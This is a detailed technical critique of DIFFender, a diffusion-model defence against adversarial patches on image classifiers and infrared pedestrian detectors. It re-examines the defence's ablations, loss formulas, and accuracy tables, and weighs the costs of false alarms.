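The prompt reaches the network through cross-attention, as in ordinary Stable Diffusion. During training, the developers dropped the text from 10% of examples so that the network could also work without it. This allows a technique called classifier-free guidance, which makes two noise estimates at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε_θ(∅) + w · (ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅))

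Here c is the prompt, ∅ is empty text, and w sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. If the prompt is empty, the second term is zero and only the surroundings determine what is plausible.

"Clean" is a vague prompt because, in a photo caption, it would more likely describe a kitchen than the absence of an attack. A prompt that named the object would be much more useful, but the defence has no reliable label for it. The target model's prediction is unsuitable because the attacker chose it. In the example of the banana and the toaster patch, using that prediction would prompt the diffusion model to paint a toaster.

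The prompts have a small measured effect, and restoration evidently works almost as well without text. On Swin-S, replacing empty prompts with "adversarial" for localisation and "clean" for restoration raised accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2% under AdvP and from 81.4% to 82.4% under LaVAN. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.0% under GDPA and from 93.2% to 92.2% on clean images. As in the Inception-v3 test, both prompts changed together, so these results don't isolate the effect of "clean".

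### One model or two

Both versions of the DIFFender paper describe a single "unified" diffusion model that does both localisation and restoration. Neither version names a checkpoint (a particular saved set of weights), and the description is consistent with two different arrangements.

The first uses ordinary Stable Diffusion to find the patch and the inpainting version to repaint it. Their noise predictors have different weights because the inpainting version went through further training. The second generation's inpainting checkpoint also had another 200,000 steps of training after the base model, according to Stability AI's *stable diffusion 2 inpainting* page. "Unified" would then mean one family of models, with two large networks to keep in memory.

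The second arrangement uses the inpainting checkpoint for both stages. This is possible in principle because, according to Replicate, a quarter of the training masks covered the entire image. With a full mask, the extra channels contain nothing about the picture, so the network has to work from the noisy latent and the text, as the ordinary model does. With an empty mask, the extra channels would contain the whole attacked image, including the patch. The network could then copy the patch into both predictions, largely removing the difference that localisation depends on.

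In the pipeline that Wei, Kang and colleagues describe, the mask guides the repainting but no later step corrects the mask, although they also say that the two stages help each other and that successful restoration refines the localisation. The stages do interact during prompt tuning, which optimises both prompts together. DiffPAD is more clearly unified, since Fu and colleagues use one pre-trained model, without text, for both stages.

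### Blanking the region instead of repainting it

To measure what restoration adds, Kang and colleagues set all pixels inside the mask to zero instead of restoring them. The table compares this version with the full defence, using learned prompts. All figures are accuracy in per cent, and the attacks under AdvP and LaVAN are adaptive.

| Target model | Version | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
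|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | No defence | 100 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| Inception-v3 | Region blanked | 86.3 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 48.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Region repainted | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| Swin-S | No defence | 100 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 78.1 | 51.6 |
| Swin-S | Region blanked | 88.7 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 69.1 |
| Swin-S | Region repainted | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 70.3 |

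Against AdvP and LaVAN, most of the accuracy gain comes from locating the patch and blanking it. Under AdvP, blanking alone raises Inception-v3's accuracy from 0 to 84.0%, and repainting adds another 4.3 points. On Swin-S, repainting adds 2.3 points. Under LaVAN, blanking accounts for 92% of the total gain on Inception-v3 and 95% on Swin-S. Once the patch is gone, a classifier can often recognise the object even though part of the image is blank.

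The proportions differ for GDPA, where repainting provides more than half of the benefit. Blanking adds 4.7 points on Inception-v3 and less than one on Swin-S. The undefended classifiers already got most of these images right, so blanking can correct few errors and can cause new ones.

Repainting gave higher accuracy than filling the hole with zeros in all ten comparisons, so the overall benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 1.2-point gain for Swin-S under RHDE amounts to only six images. The ablation doesn't establish that a diffusion model is necessary, however, because zero is a crude fill. Depending on how the software scales colours, it means black or mid-grey, and either can leave a sharp-edged shape that is rare in the classifier's training data. Filling the hole with the average colour around it, or using an older inpainting method, might capture much of the same gain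 with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### False alarms and the missing rule

Repainting raises clean accuracy by 5.1 points on both classifiers, at least as much as it raises accuracy under AdvP or LaVAN. Much of its benefit therefore comes from repairing damage done by masks placed where there was no patch.

The undefended classifier gets every clean test image right, so any error on a clean image after blanking must come from a false mask. Inception-v3 gets 70 of the 512 clean images wrong (13.7%), so localisation marked something in at least that many. The true number is probably higher, because blanking an area of sky would rarely change the answer. Repainting instead of blanking cuts the errors from 70 to 44 on Inception-v3 and from 58 to 32 on Swin-S.

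This matters for the plan to run restoration only when there is an attack. Wei, Kang and colleagues reason that real attacks affect only a small share of images, but they don't give a rule for deciding whether an image has been attacked. The obvious rule is to restore whenever the mask is not empty. If one image in 1,000 had a patch and false masks were as common as in the Inception-v3 test, at least 136 clean images would go through the slow stage for each attacked one.

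Requiring a minimum mask size would remove some false alarms, but it would also let small patches through. Even a patch covering 0.5% of the image reduces Inception-v3's accuracy to 64.3%. DiffPAD treats an image as clean if its restoration error is below 62. This threshold applies only to DiffPAD's own error measure, but other researchers can test it because Fu and colleagues published it.

In the blanked results, Swin-S is oddly more accurate on images with an AdvP patch (92.2%) than on clean images (88.7%). The scaling of the difference map may explain this. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, a patch pushes the background below the threshold, whereas in a clean image some ordinary scenery always exceeds it. The learned prompts could also be responsible, because they come only from attacked images. With 512 images, the 3.5-point gap could be partly chance.

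### Plausible content in place of the hidden content

The network never receives the pixels under the patch, so its output can't hold more information about them than the surroundings and what it learned in training already provide. It can turn that information into a complete picture of a kind the classifier can handle. Wei, Kang and colleagues write that restoration recovers meaning that the patch had covered, which is true only in this limited sense. The restored tree branches they single out in their examples look right, but many other branches would have too.

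The limit matters most when the patch covers the feature that identifies the object. Take a speed-limit sign with a patch over its first digit, so that only the 0 is visible. Suppose that, judging by the road, the sign is a 30 with probability 0.5, a 50 with probability 0.3 and an 80 with probability 0.2. (The numbers are invented.) An ideal inpainting model draws each digit as often as it is likely to be right. Over many such signs, the repainted digit matches the true one with probability

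0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Always guessing 30 would be right half the time, which is better than random repainting does with the same evidence. Repainting the sign many times and taking the most common answer would only match that accuracy. A sign that really says 30 also comes out as 80 in a fifth of the runs. Because the finished picture shows a complete sign, the classifier may well be confident about a digit that the diffusion model made up. A blank area would show that something was missing. A cautious system could pass the mask along with the picture and treat any answer that depends on the repainted area as uncertain.

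A patch can also completely cover a small object, such as a distant pedestrian. If the visible scene is an empty road, the most plausible filling is more road. Repainting then removes the patch without restoring the pedestrian, so an object detector cannot find the person.

Inpainting models can produce convincing scenes that never existed. *Structure Disruption* (2025), which proposes a way to protect photographs from malicious editing, describes attackers who mask everything in a person's photo except the face and have an inpainting model generate the rest. Its examples include false nudity and a White House background. The prompts in those cases specified the false content, whereas "clean" doesn't specify any particular content. These examples don't show how often a model would produce a false scene when used in a defence.

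Tests on infrared images give more direct evidence that invented content can do harm. Wei, Kang and colleagues ran the original DIFFender on infrared photographs of pedestrians in which the detector YOLOv3 had found every person. With the defence on, the detector failed on 42.2% of the images, although none had a patch. They suggest that DIFFender struggles with infrared partly because restoration paints in material typical of colour photographs. In a related test, they added a learned infrared term to the prompts. Using it for restoration alone cut failures on clean images from 22.7% to 14.8%, while using it for localisation alone cut them only to 19.5%. This suggests that the repainted content was a bigger problem than the masks.

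The ImageNet tests provide less evidence about hidden features, because AdvP and LaVAN place patches at random and will often miss the object's most important part. When the defence fails, the accuracy figures also don't show whether the mask or the repainting was at fault. Running restoration with the true patch outline instead of the estimated mask would separate the two causes.

### Whether random repainting stops attackers

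Wei, Kang and colleagues see the randomness of restoration as an advantage. They argue that the longer diffusion process adds more randomness, which helps maintain accuracy under adaptive attack, and they cite earlier work that trained randomness into a classifier.

The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because repainting a blank region makes its content both realistic and random. If randomness gave much extra protection, repainting should help more under adaptive attack than on clean images, where there is no attacker to confuse. On Inception-v3, it adds 5.1 points on clean images, 4.3 under AdvP and 5.1 under LaVAN. On Swin-S, it adds 5.1, 2.3 and 4.1 points, respectively. Realistic content alone could account for these gains.

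There is also a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from randomness in the repainting. When the mask covers the whole patch, the inpainting network receives none of the attacker's pattern, so there is nothing for the randomness to disrupt. When localisation misses the patch entirely, repainting leaves it in place. Random content could help when part of the patch remains, because the attacker must make that part work alongside many possible fillings. The random noise used in localisation may matter more, since it affects whether the mask covers the patch.

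A direct test would use an attacker who averages over many runs, and compare restoration with fresh noise on each run to restoration with the same noise every time. It should also count repeated attempts, because if the defence stops a given patch in 90% of independent runs, an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* analyses this resubmission risk for purification defences, and *DiffBreak* (2024) proposes a majority vote over several purified copies because a single random run is too fragile. A vote would require DIFFender to run its slowest stage several times per image.

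## Learning the prompts from a few attacked images, including infrared ones

The words "adversarial" and "clean" are guesses about which text will best steer the diffusion model. Prompt tuning replaces them with vectors and adjusts these by gradient descent on a few attacked images, keeping the diffusion model's weights fixed. For Inception-v3 under AdvP, this raises accuracy to 88.3%, compared with 77.9% for the hand-written words and 76.4% for no text. Wei, Kang and colleagues also use prompt tuning to adapt DIFFender to infrared cameras.

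### From words to vectors

A text encoder first looks up each word or word fragment in a table of vectors. CLIP's table has about 49,000 entries, and a hand-written prompt can only use those vectors. Wei, Kang and colleagues bypass the table by building each of their two prompts from 16 vectors of the same length as the table's entries. These vectors start from chosen words or random numbers, and training can then change them to any values.

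In the infrared work, each vector has 768 numbers, which matches the first generation of Stable Diffusion (the second uses 1,024). At that length, each prompt has 12,288 adjustable numbers and the pair has 24,576, compared with hundreds of millions of weights in the noise predictor they guide.

The tuning set is eight images with AdvP patches, each covering 5% of the picture. The defender also needs the clean original of each image and the true outline of its patch, both of which are easy to get by pasting in the patches oneself. Every cell of the latent grid has its own label, so even eight images at 512×512 pixels provide 32,768 labelled cells, about 1,600 of them in patches. Neighbouring cells are very similar, however, so the choice of images may still matter. The published tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much it would vary with a different eight images.

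### Three losses

Tuning minimises the sum of three losses with respect to both prompts:

L_PT = L_CE + L_1 + d

The mask loss, L_CE, compares the estimated mask M̂ with the true mask M. The pixel loss, L_1 = |x_r − x|, is the distance between the restored image x_r and the clean image x. The feature loss, d, passes both images through a neural network and compares their activations at several layers. At each position it scales the features to unit length, subtracts one set from the other, weights the channels and squares the result, then averages over positions and sums over layers. Two pictures of a tree with different branches can have similar features even if their pixels differ greatly, so this loss suits a restoration that can be plausible but not exact.

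Wei, Kang and colleagues don't specify which network supplies the features for this loss. They cite as inspiration a denoiser trained to preserve the target model's internal features and a measure of perceptual similarity that uses a standard network. The formula closely follows the similarity measure. If the features come from the target model, the restoration prompt is partly fitted to that model, and a defender might need to tune it again for another model.

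The mask loss has a more serious problem. The paper gives it as

L_CE = −Σ M_i log M̂_i

where i runs over the elements of the mask. In the background M_i is 0, so the term vanishes whatever the value of M̂_i. Marking clean pixels therefore costs nothing, and a mask that covers the entire image gets a perfect loss of zero. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label has a second term, −Σ (1 − M_i) log(1 − M̂_i), which penalises false alarms.

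If only the first two of four cells contain the patch, an estimate of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 is nearly right, and its loss under the printed formula is 0.21. An estimate of 0.99 in all four cells wrongly marks the last two as patch, yet its loss is only 0.02. Including the second term raises the losses to 0.42 and 9.23, so the nearly correct estimate then has a much lower loss.

### How the training signal passes the threshold

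If tuning used the printed loss, something else must have kept the mask from spreading. The pixel and feature losses could do this, because repainting correct background moves the image away from the original. But they can only affect the localisation prompt if gradients pass back through the threshold that makes the mask. The threshold blocks them because a small change in a cell's value usually leaves its output unchanged at 0 or 1, so the slope is zero.

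The straight-through estimator is a common way around this. It applies the threshold normally on the forward pass but treats its slope as 1 on the backward pass. Wei, Kang and colleagues mention it for the adaptive attack on DIFFender but not for prompt tuning.

The mask loss probably avoids the threshold. If M̂ held only zeros and ones, every missed patch cell would contribute −log 0, which is infinite. The loss must therefore use the difference map before binarisation, or some other smoothed version of the mask, which lets it train the localisation prompt directly.

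The ablation suggests that the other two losses contribute very little to learning localisation. Without the mask loss, accuracy under AdvP is 76.2%, almost the same as with empty prompts. A patch left in the picture creates a large pixel distance, so if the pixel loss had updated the localisation prompt, the prompt should have learned to cover patches.

In that case, those losses can't have done much to restrain the mask either, but normalisation might have. If the software scales the difference map so that its values add up to 1, raising the background values lowers the patch values, and the printed loss is smallest when the map matches the true mask. Scaling the largest value to 1 would not be enough, since a uniformly high map would still have zero loss. The paper mentions normalising the map but not how. The code may also include the standard second term that the paper leaves out, or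 tuning may stop before the mask spreads.

### What each loss adds

The table combines two ablations on Inception-v3. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Prompts | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 89.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Hand-written | 87.3 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 47.8 |
| Learned without mask loss | 91.8 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 72.3 | 49.2 |
| Learned without pixel loss | 88.3 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 73.8 | 52.7 |
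| Learned without feature loss | 90.2 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 52.0 |
| Learned with all three | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Under AdvP, removing the mask loss lowers accuracy by 12.1 points, while removing either of the other two losses lowers it by 1.2 points, or about six of the 512 images. The pixel loss has its largest effect on clean images, where accuracy falls by 3.1 points without it. Wei, Kang and colleagues attribute this to poorer restoration. A mask that marks too much background would also lower accuracy, so the drop doesn't show which stage the pixel loss improves.

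Comparing these results with the test that blanked the masked region helps show where the overall gain comes from. With learned prompts and no repainting, Inception-v3 reached 84.0% under AdvP, 7.6 points above the complete defence with empty prompts. Most of the improvement under AdvP must therefore come from better masks. Under LaVAN, both versions reached 66.8%, so better masks roughly make up for the lack of repainting.

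A better threshold can't explain all of the improvement, because the learned prompts also raise accuracy on clean images. Still, a fair comparison would use the same eight images to choose the best threshold for empty prompts, since lowering the threshold alone added 4.6 points under AdvP in the 2023 preprint.

Learned prompts help most against AdvP, the attack that supplied the tuning images. Compared with empty prompts, they add 11.9 points under AdvP and between 3.9 and 6.5 under the other attacks, including RHDE, which uses ordinary stickers. So the learned vectors are partly specialised to AdvP, but they also help against patches that look different.

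### Is it the language that helps?

Wei, Kang and colleagues argue that prompt tuning benefits from the broad range of meanings a large text encoder has learned. Their results give little support to the idea that the gain comes from meaning, because on Inception-v3 under AdvP the two hand-written words achieve only about an eighth of the learned vectors' gain.

Hand-written prompts lower accuracy in five of the 13 settings where they can be compared with empty prompts, across the two ImageNet classifiers and a face recognition model. They raise it in six and make no difference in two. The losses are all on clean images or under GDPA, and the gains are all under AdvP, LaVAN or RHDE.

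This pattern would make sense if "adversarial" made localisation mark more of every image. That would catch more real patches but also damage clean images and GDPA images, most of which the classifiers get right even without a defence. No one has published the mask sizes that would confirm this. One of the five losses also needs checking, because the drop for faces under GDPA, from 79.3% to 77.0%, exactly matches the figures given for Swin-S under GDPA. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

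Learned vectors can work without meaning anything because the difference map compares two predictions, only one of which receives the prompt. Tuning can search for vectors that change this prediction strongly where the image resembles a patch and very little elsewhere. The prompt then serves as a small set of adjustable parameters that make the noise predictor act as a patch detector, and the text encoder is just a convenient place to add them.

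With empty prompts, the defence finds regions that the diffusion model reconstructs inconsistently. Once the prompts are learned, it also relies on labelled examples of patches, as SAC does. The higher accuracy after tuning therefore does not show how well adversarial anomaly perception works by itself.

Learned prompts might help because the text encoder knows language, or only because they add values that can be tuned. An experiment could test this by tuning the same number of values elsewhere in the diffusion model, on the same eight images. If that worked equally well, the text encoder's knowledge of language would be irrelevant. Another useful check would be to compare vectors that start from the word "adversarial" with vectors that start from random numbers.

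### A token for infrared images

Infrared cameras record heat, and their images have no colour and little texture. People can hide from an infrared pedestrian detector by wearing pieces of insulating material, which appear as patches of a different temperature. Wei, Kang and colleagues extended DIFFender to these attacks in a 2025 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, and describe the result as the first defence aimed at infrared patches.

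Infrared pictures make up only a small part of the diffusion model's training data, so its idea of a natural image is mostly a colour photograph. To correct this, the extension adds one more learned vector to the prompts, the infrared domain constrained token. It comes from ten ordinary infrared images and requires no attacks or masks. The steps are:

1. Put a placeholder for the new token into fixed phrases such as "a picture in the style of" followed by the token.
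2. Encode an infrared image and add noise to the latent.
3. Have the frozen noise predictor estimate the noise, with the phrase as its prompt.
4. Adjust the token's 768 numbers to reduce the squared error of the estimate, and repeat.

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but training updates only the token. The token that most helps the network remove noise from infrared images is one that steers its predictions toward infrared images. Image generation researchers use the same technique, called textual inversion, to make a model generate a new style or object.

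The token is then added to both prompts and stays fixed while prompt tuning adjusts the other vectors on eight attacked infrared images. The diffusion model never changes, so removing the token can't damage its performance on colour photographs. But the other vectors are also specific to infrared, so a system with both kinds of camera would have to store two sets of prompts, which takes very little memory, and choose the right one for each image.

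### Losses for temperature and edges

Infrared tuning adds two losses to the three already described. The temperature non-uniformity correction loss discourages the uneven spots that insulating patches create:

L_TNC = 0.4 · L_uniform + 0.6 · L_detail

L_uniform is the variation in pixel values within a small window, averaged over all window positions in the restored image. A flat grey image would score zero, so L_detail has to preserve the content. L_detail uses structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images and is lower for different ones.

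The paper sets L_detail equal to SSIM, which increases with similarity, so minimising this term would penalise good restorations. A perfect restoration would add 0.6 to the total loss, while one with no resemblance to the original would add about zero. The intended term is presumably 1 − SSIM. The results support this reading, since adding L_TNC greatly improves performance on clean images, and rewarding dissimilarity would be unlikely to do that.

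The edge loss compares outlines, which carry much of the information in an infrared image:

L_IE = 0.7 · L_D(E(I), E(I_r)) + 0.3 · L_D(1 − E(I), 1 − E(I_r))

Here I is the clean image, I_r is the restored one, and E marks edge pixels with 1 and all others with 0. L_D is the Dice loss, which is 1 minus twice the number of pixels marked in both maps, divided by the total marked in each. Suppose that both images have 10,000 pixels, 100 of them edges, and that 80 edge pixels coincide. The Dice loss is 0.2 for the edges but only 0.002 for everything else. The edges therefore dominate the total even before the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favour them. (A strict 0-or-1 edge map would block gradients as the mask threshold does, so tuning needs a smooth version or an approximation here as well.)

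The two losses conflict at the outline of a warm body against a cool background, where the temperature loss penalises the sharp change and the edge loss penalises smoothing it.

### Tests on pedestrians

The tests use LLVIP, a dataset of street scenes photographed in low light with paired visible and infrared cameras. Wei, Kang and colleagues cropped the infrared images to the pedestrians. They used 3,784 of the cropped images to retrain two object detectors, the single-stage YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. From a test set of 1,220 images, they chose 128 that the target model recognised with high confidence.

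They used two attacks, with patches that cover about 15% of the person. Adversarial Infrared Patches (AIP) optimises the shapes and positions of patches rather than a pattern inside them. The Unified Adversarial Patch (UAP) is designed for both visible and infrared images. An attack succeeds if the detector's confidence in the pedestrian falls below 0.5. The table gives the percentage of images on which this happens, so lower is better. The clean rows have no patches, so the defence causes the failures there.

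| Detector and images | No defence | JPEG compression | Total variation minimisation | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, clean | 0.0 | 1.6 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| YOLOv3, AIP | 84.4 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 14.8 |
| YOLOv3, UAP | 89.1 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, clean | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, AIP | 86.7 | 85.9 | 47.7 | 17.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, UAP | 78.1 | 74.2 | 47.7 | 19.5 |

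DIFFender reduces attack success by 58 to 79 percentage points. The best of the five other defences is total variation minimisation, which smooths the image while trying to keep its main edges. About half or more of the attacks still succeed against it. However, all five are general methods of cleaning up images, and none is designed to locate a patch. SAC, which was designed for object detectors, would have been a harder comparison.

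JPEG compression barely affects AIP, although it stopped most of the fixed patches in Fu and colleagues' ImageNet tests. AIP relies on shape and position, which survive compression, so a slight disturbance of the image wouldn't explain DIFFender's success against it. However, Wei, Kang and colleagues don't describe an adaptive version of either infrared attack, so the results apply to attackers who optimise against the detector, not against the defence.

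On clean images, DIFFender causes YOLOv3 to miss nine of the 128 pedestrians (7.0%), all of whom it had found with high confidence without the defence. If p is the share of images with an AIP patch, the detector misses a fraction 0.844p of the pedestrians without the defence and 0.148p + 0.070(1 − p) with it. The two are equal when p is about 9%, and below that the defence increases the total number of missed pedestrians. For the other three combinations of attack and detector, this threshold is between 7% and 9%.

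Attacks are likely to be much rarer than that on an ordinary street. At one attacked image in 1,000, DIFFender would prevent about 0.7 misses per 1,000 images and cause about 70. A guarded site might still accept this if missing an intruder is far worse than missing a passer-by. A system that watches video also has more than one frame in which to find each person. But for continuous use, failures on clean images are a bigger problem than the attacks that still get through. Under UAP, YOLOv3 fails on only four more images than with no patch.

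### What the token and the losses contribute

Three separate ablations on YOLOv3 measure the effects of the token and the new losses, alone and combined. The figures are again percentages of images on which the detector fails.

| Version | Clean | AIP | UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DIFFender | 42.2 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| Token only | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| New losses only | 22.7 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Token and new losses | 7.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 |

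On clean images, the two additions help by similar amounts, and their combined benefit is close to the sum of their separate benefits. Under UAP, neither helps on its own, but together they cut failures by more than half. Three rows show the same 24.2% (31 of the 128 images), which may be chance.

The original version fails more often on clean images than under the UAP attack, much like Swin-S in the ImageNet test with blanked regions. The scaling of the difference map may again be the cause.

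The token helps more in the restoration prompt than in the localisation prompt, both on clean images and under attack. Under AIP, the version with only the new losses fails 27.3% of the time. Adding the token to the localisation prompt lowers this to 20.3%, and adding it to the restoration prompt instead lowers it to 18.0%. The gap is wider under UAP, where the failure rate is 21.9% with the token in the localisation prompt and 15.6% with it in the restoration prompt.

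The temperature loss mainly reduces failures on clean images. With the token in place, it cuts them from 25.0% to 4.7%, but it cuts failures under AIP only from 28.9% to 23.4%. Adding the edge loss then lowers failures under AIP to 14.8% and under UAP from 21.9% to 10.2%, while failures on clean images rise to 7.0%, a difference of three images. Wei, Kang and colleagues propose that the edge loss helps localisation recognise patch outlines. This may be so, but the loss compares only the restored and clean images, and it can influence the mask only if its gradient passes through the threshold. It may instead be improving the outlines in the restored image.

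### Patches worn by a person

For a physical test, Wei, Kang and colleagues had a person wear UAP patches in front of an infrared camera and ran YOLOv3 with and without the defence. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Condition | No defence | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 76.6 | 19.5 |
| Turned by 15° | 65.6 | 24.2 |
| Turned by 30° | 53.9 | 28.9 |
| Different distances | 69.5 | 18.8 |
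| Different postures | 63.3 | 21.1 |

The defence helps in every condition, but its benefit shrinks as the person turns. It prevents about three-quarters of the successful attacks when the person faces the camera and just under half at 30°. The attack becomes weaker at an angle, so the rise from 19.5% to 28.9% must come from the defence working less well or from the pose making the person harder to detect after repainting. Running the defence on the same footage without patches would help separate these causes by showing how many pedestrians it hides by itself at each angle.

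## How accurate the text-guided method is, and what it costs

DIFFender's main test uses 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier labels correctly. Wei, Kang and colleagues set the patch size to 5% of the image and run each attack for 100 iterations. The table compares the percentage accuracy of DIFFender, using its learned prompts, with that of SAC and Jedi, which also find and remove the patch. In the adaptive columns, the attacker optimises the patch against both the defence and the classifier.

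| Target model | Defence | Clean | AdvP (adaptive) | LaVAN (adaptive) | GDPA (not adaptive) | RHDE (not adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | None | 100 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| Inception-v3 | SAC | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 74.6 | 47.7 |
| Inception-v3 | DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| Swin-S | None | 100 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 78.1 | 51.6 |
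| Swin-S | SAC | 93.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 54.9 |
| Swin-S | Jedi | 93.4 | 89.1 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 67.6 |
| Swin-S | DIFFender | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 70.3 |

DIFFender has the highest accuracy under every attack on both classifiers, but how much it helps depends on the kind of patch. On Inception-v3, AdvP makes the classifier wrong on every image, and DIFFender brings accuracy back to 88.3%. RHDE, which places an ordinary sticker, is a weaker attack that leaves the undefended classifier with 39.8% accuracy, but DIFFender raises this only to 53.5%, undoing less than a quarter of the damage. On Swin-S, it undoes about 39% of the damage from RHDE. The prompts came from AdvP patches alone, so tuning them on a few images with stickers might improve the RHDE results.

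### The lead over older methods

SAC's accuracy is close to DIFFender's against noise-like patches. Under AdvP, DIFFender leads by 4.1 points on Inception-v3 (21 images) and 1.7 points on Swin-S (nine images). Under LaVAN, it leads by 6.7 and 1.3 points. Its lead is largest under RHDE, the attack both methods handle worst, at 12.5 and 15.4 points, because SAC hardly responds to stickers.

DIFFender's lead over SAC under AdvP also depends on prompt tuning, which used images with the same attack and patch size as the test. With empty prompts, DIFFender reaches 76.4% on Inception-v3 and 89.8% on Swin-S, and SAC does better on both. The diffusion model finds many patches without training on attacks, but it needs some labelled examples to overtake SAC, whose segmentation network was trained on attacked images.

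Jedi reaches 89.1% under AdvP on Swin-S but only 12.1% under LaVAN. Wei, Kang and colleagues suggest that the training of its autoencoder ties it to one style of patch. Feature norm clipping, which limits unusually large activations inside the target model, reaches 61.3% under AdvP on Inception-v3 but only 6.3% on Swin-S, probably because it was designed for convolutional networks.

Local gradient smoothing, which has no generative model, does surprisingly well on Swin-S when the attacker ignores the defence. It reaches 82.0% under GDPA and 69.1% under RHDE, respectively two and six images behind DIFFender. Its accuracy under adaptive AdvP is much lower, at 65.6%. In every Swin-S column, at least one of SAC and local gradient smoothing comes within two points of DIFFender, but neither does so in all columns. The case for DIFFender is therefore strongest when the defender doesn't know what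 kind of patch to expect.

### Small and large patches

Wei, Kang and colleagues also vary the size of the AdvP patch on Inception-v3. The 5% row repeats the adaptive results above, so the other rows presumably show adaptive results too.

| Patch size (share of image) | No defence | Jedi | SAC | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3 | 61.7 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| 1% | 50.8 | 56.4 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
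| 5% | 0.0 | 67.6 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 42.2 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| 15% | 0.0 | 33.8 | 34.8 | 56.6 |

DIFFender leads at every patch size, although its prompts came only from 5% patches. Its lead over SAC grows from about 4 points at the smallest sizes to 22 points at 15%. Wei, Kang and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned from text and images together. Testing the version with empty prompts at each size would show whether the text contributes.

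Accuracy still falls by nearly 32 points as the patch grows from 5% to 15% of the image. In a 512×512 image, a square patch covering 15% is almost 200 pixels wide and may hide most of the object. The inpainting model then has to generate most of the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise. The masks may also get worse as patches grow, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

DIFFender handles small patches better than its coarse latent grid might suggest. When the patch covers 0.5% of the image, DIFFender raises accuracy from 64.3% to 86.1%. This is slightly lower than its accuracy at 5%, even though the smaller patch is a weaker attack. Localisation may miss more of the small patches, but the difference is only 11 images. At 0.5%, Jedi makes the classifier slightly less accurate than it is with no defence.

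### Other classifiers

In their 2023 preprint, Kang and colleagues tested whether learned prompts work with classifiers that were not used to tune them. They tuned prompts with Inception-v3 and Swin-S, then used those prompts to protect ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 on 256 images.

The results for ViT-B-16 are close to those for Swin-S. Accuracy rises from 1.1% to 88.2% under AdvP and from 1.8% to 84.6% under LaVAN, while clean accuracy is 90.3%. ResNet-50 does worse, reaching 72.1% under AdvP and 55.6% under LaVAN. Its clean accuracy drops to 77.0%, so the defence causes it to misclassify nearly one in four images that had no patch. Under GDPA, its accuracy rises only from 73.8% to 76.2%.

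DIFFender doesn't use the classifier to make a mask or repaint an image. If the prompts were the same, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 should therefore have received much the same images, and the gap in clean accuracy would come from ResNet-50's greater sensitivity to repainting. But Kang and colleagues don't say which set of prompts they used with each classifier, so different prompts could also explain the gap. Either way, a defender can't assume that the clean accuracy measured on one classifier will hold for another.

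These models are all old, with Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 dating from 2015, ViT-B-16 from 2020 and Swin-S from 2021. In the preprint, the two transformers lose less accuracy on clean images than the two convolutional networks. This might mean that newer architectures tolerate repainting better, but four classifiers are too few to establish that.

### Faces

Wei, Kang and colleagues test face recognition with FaceNet, another model from 2015, on the photo collection Labeled Faces in the Wild, without tuning the prompts again. DIFFender raises accuracy from 56.3% to 81.1% under GDPA and from 42.8% to 60.7% under RHDE. SAC reaches 77.3% and 43.2%, and Jedi 74.2% and 43.9%. None of the three defences lowers accuracy on clean images.

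The method's clean accuracy is perfect on faces but lower on ImageNet. Portraits resemble each other far more than ImageNet photographs do, so they may contain fewer objects that the diffusion model reconstructs inconsistently. JPEG compression cuts clean accuracy on faces to 44.1%. A defence that leaves most of the face unchanged has an advantage when recognition depends on fine local detail.

The RHDE result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test seems to have used only 28 faces. The 2023 preprint lists eight different accuracies under RHDE, ranging from 3.6% to 60.7%, and all are multiples of 1/28. If so, FaceNet recognised 12 of the 28 faces without a defence, 17 with DIFFender and 15 with local gradient smoothing, which also reduced clean accuracy to 60.9%. The later figures for SAC and Jedi are not multiples of 1/28, so they apparently come from a different number of images.

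### Printed patches

For a physical test, Wei, Kang and colleagues chose ten common object categories from ImageNet. They computed the patches digitally, then put stickers in the same positions on real objects and filmed the objects. Each condition has 256 frames, and the target model is Inception-v3. Yaw is rotation to the left or right, and pitch is rotation up or down. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

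| Condition | No defence | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 28.9 | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Yaw of 15° | 34.8 | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Yaw of 30° | 41.8 | 66.4 | 77.7 |
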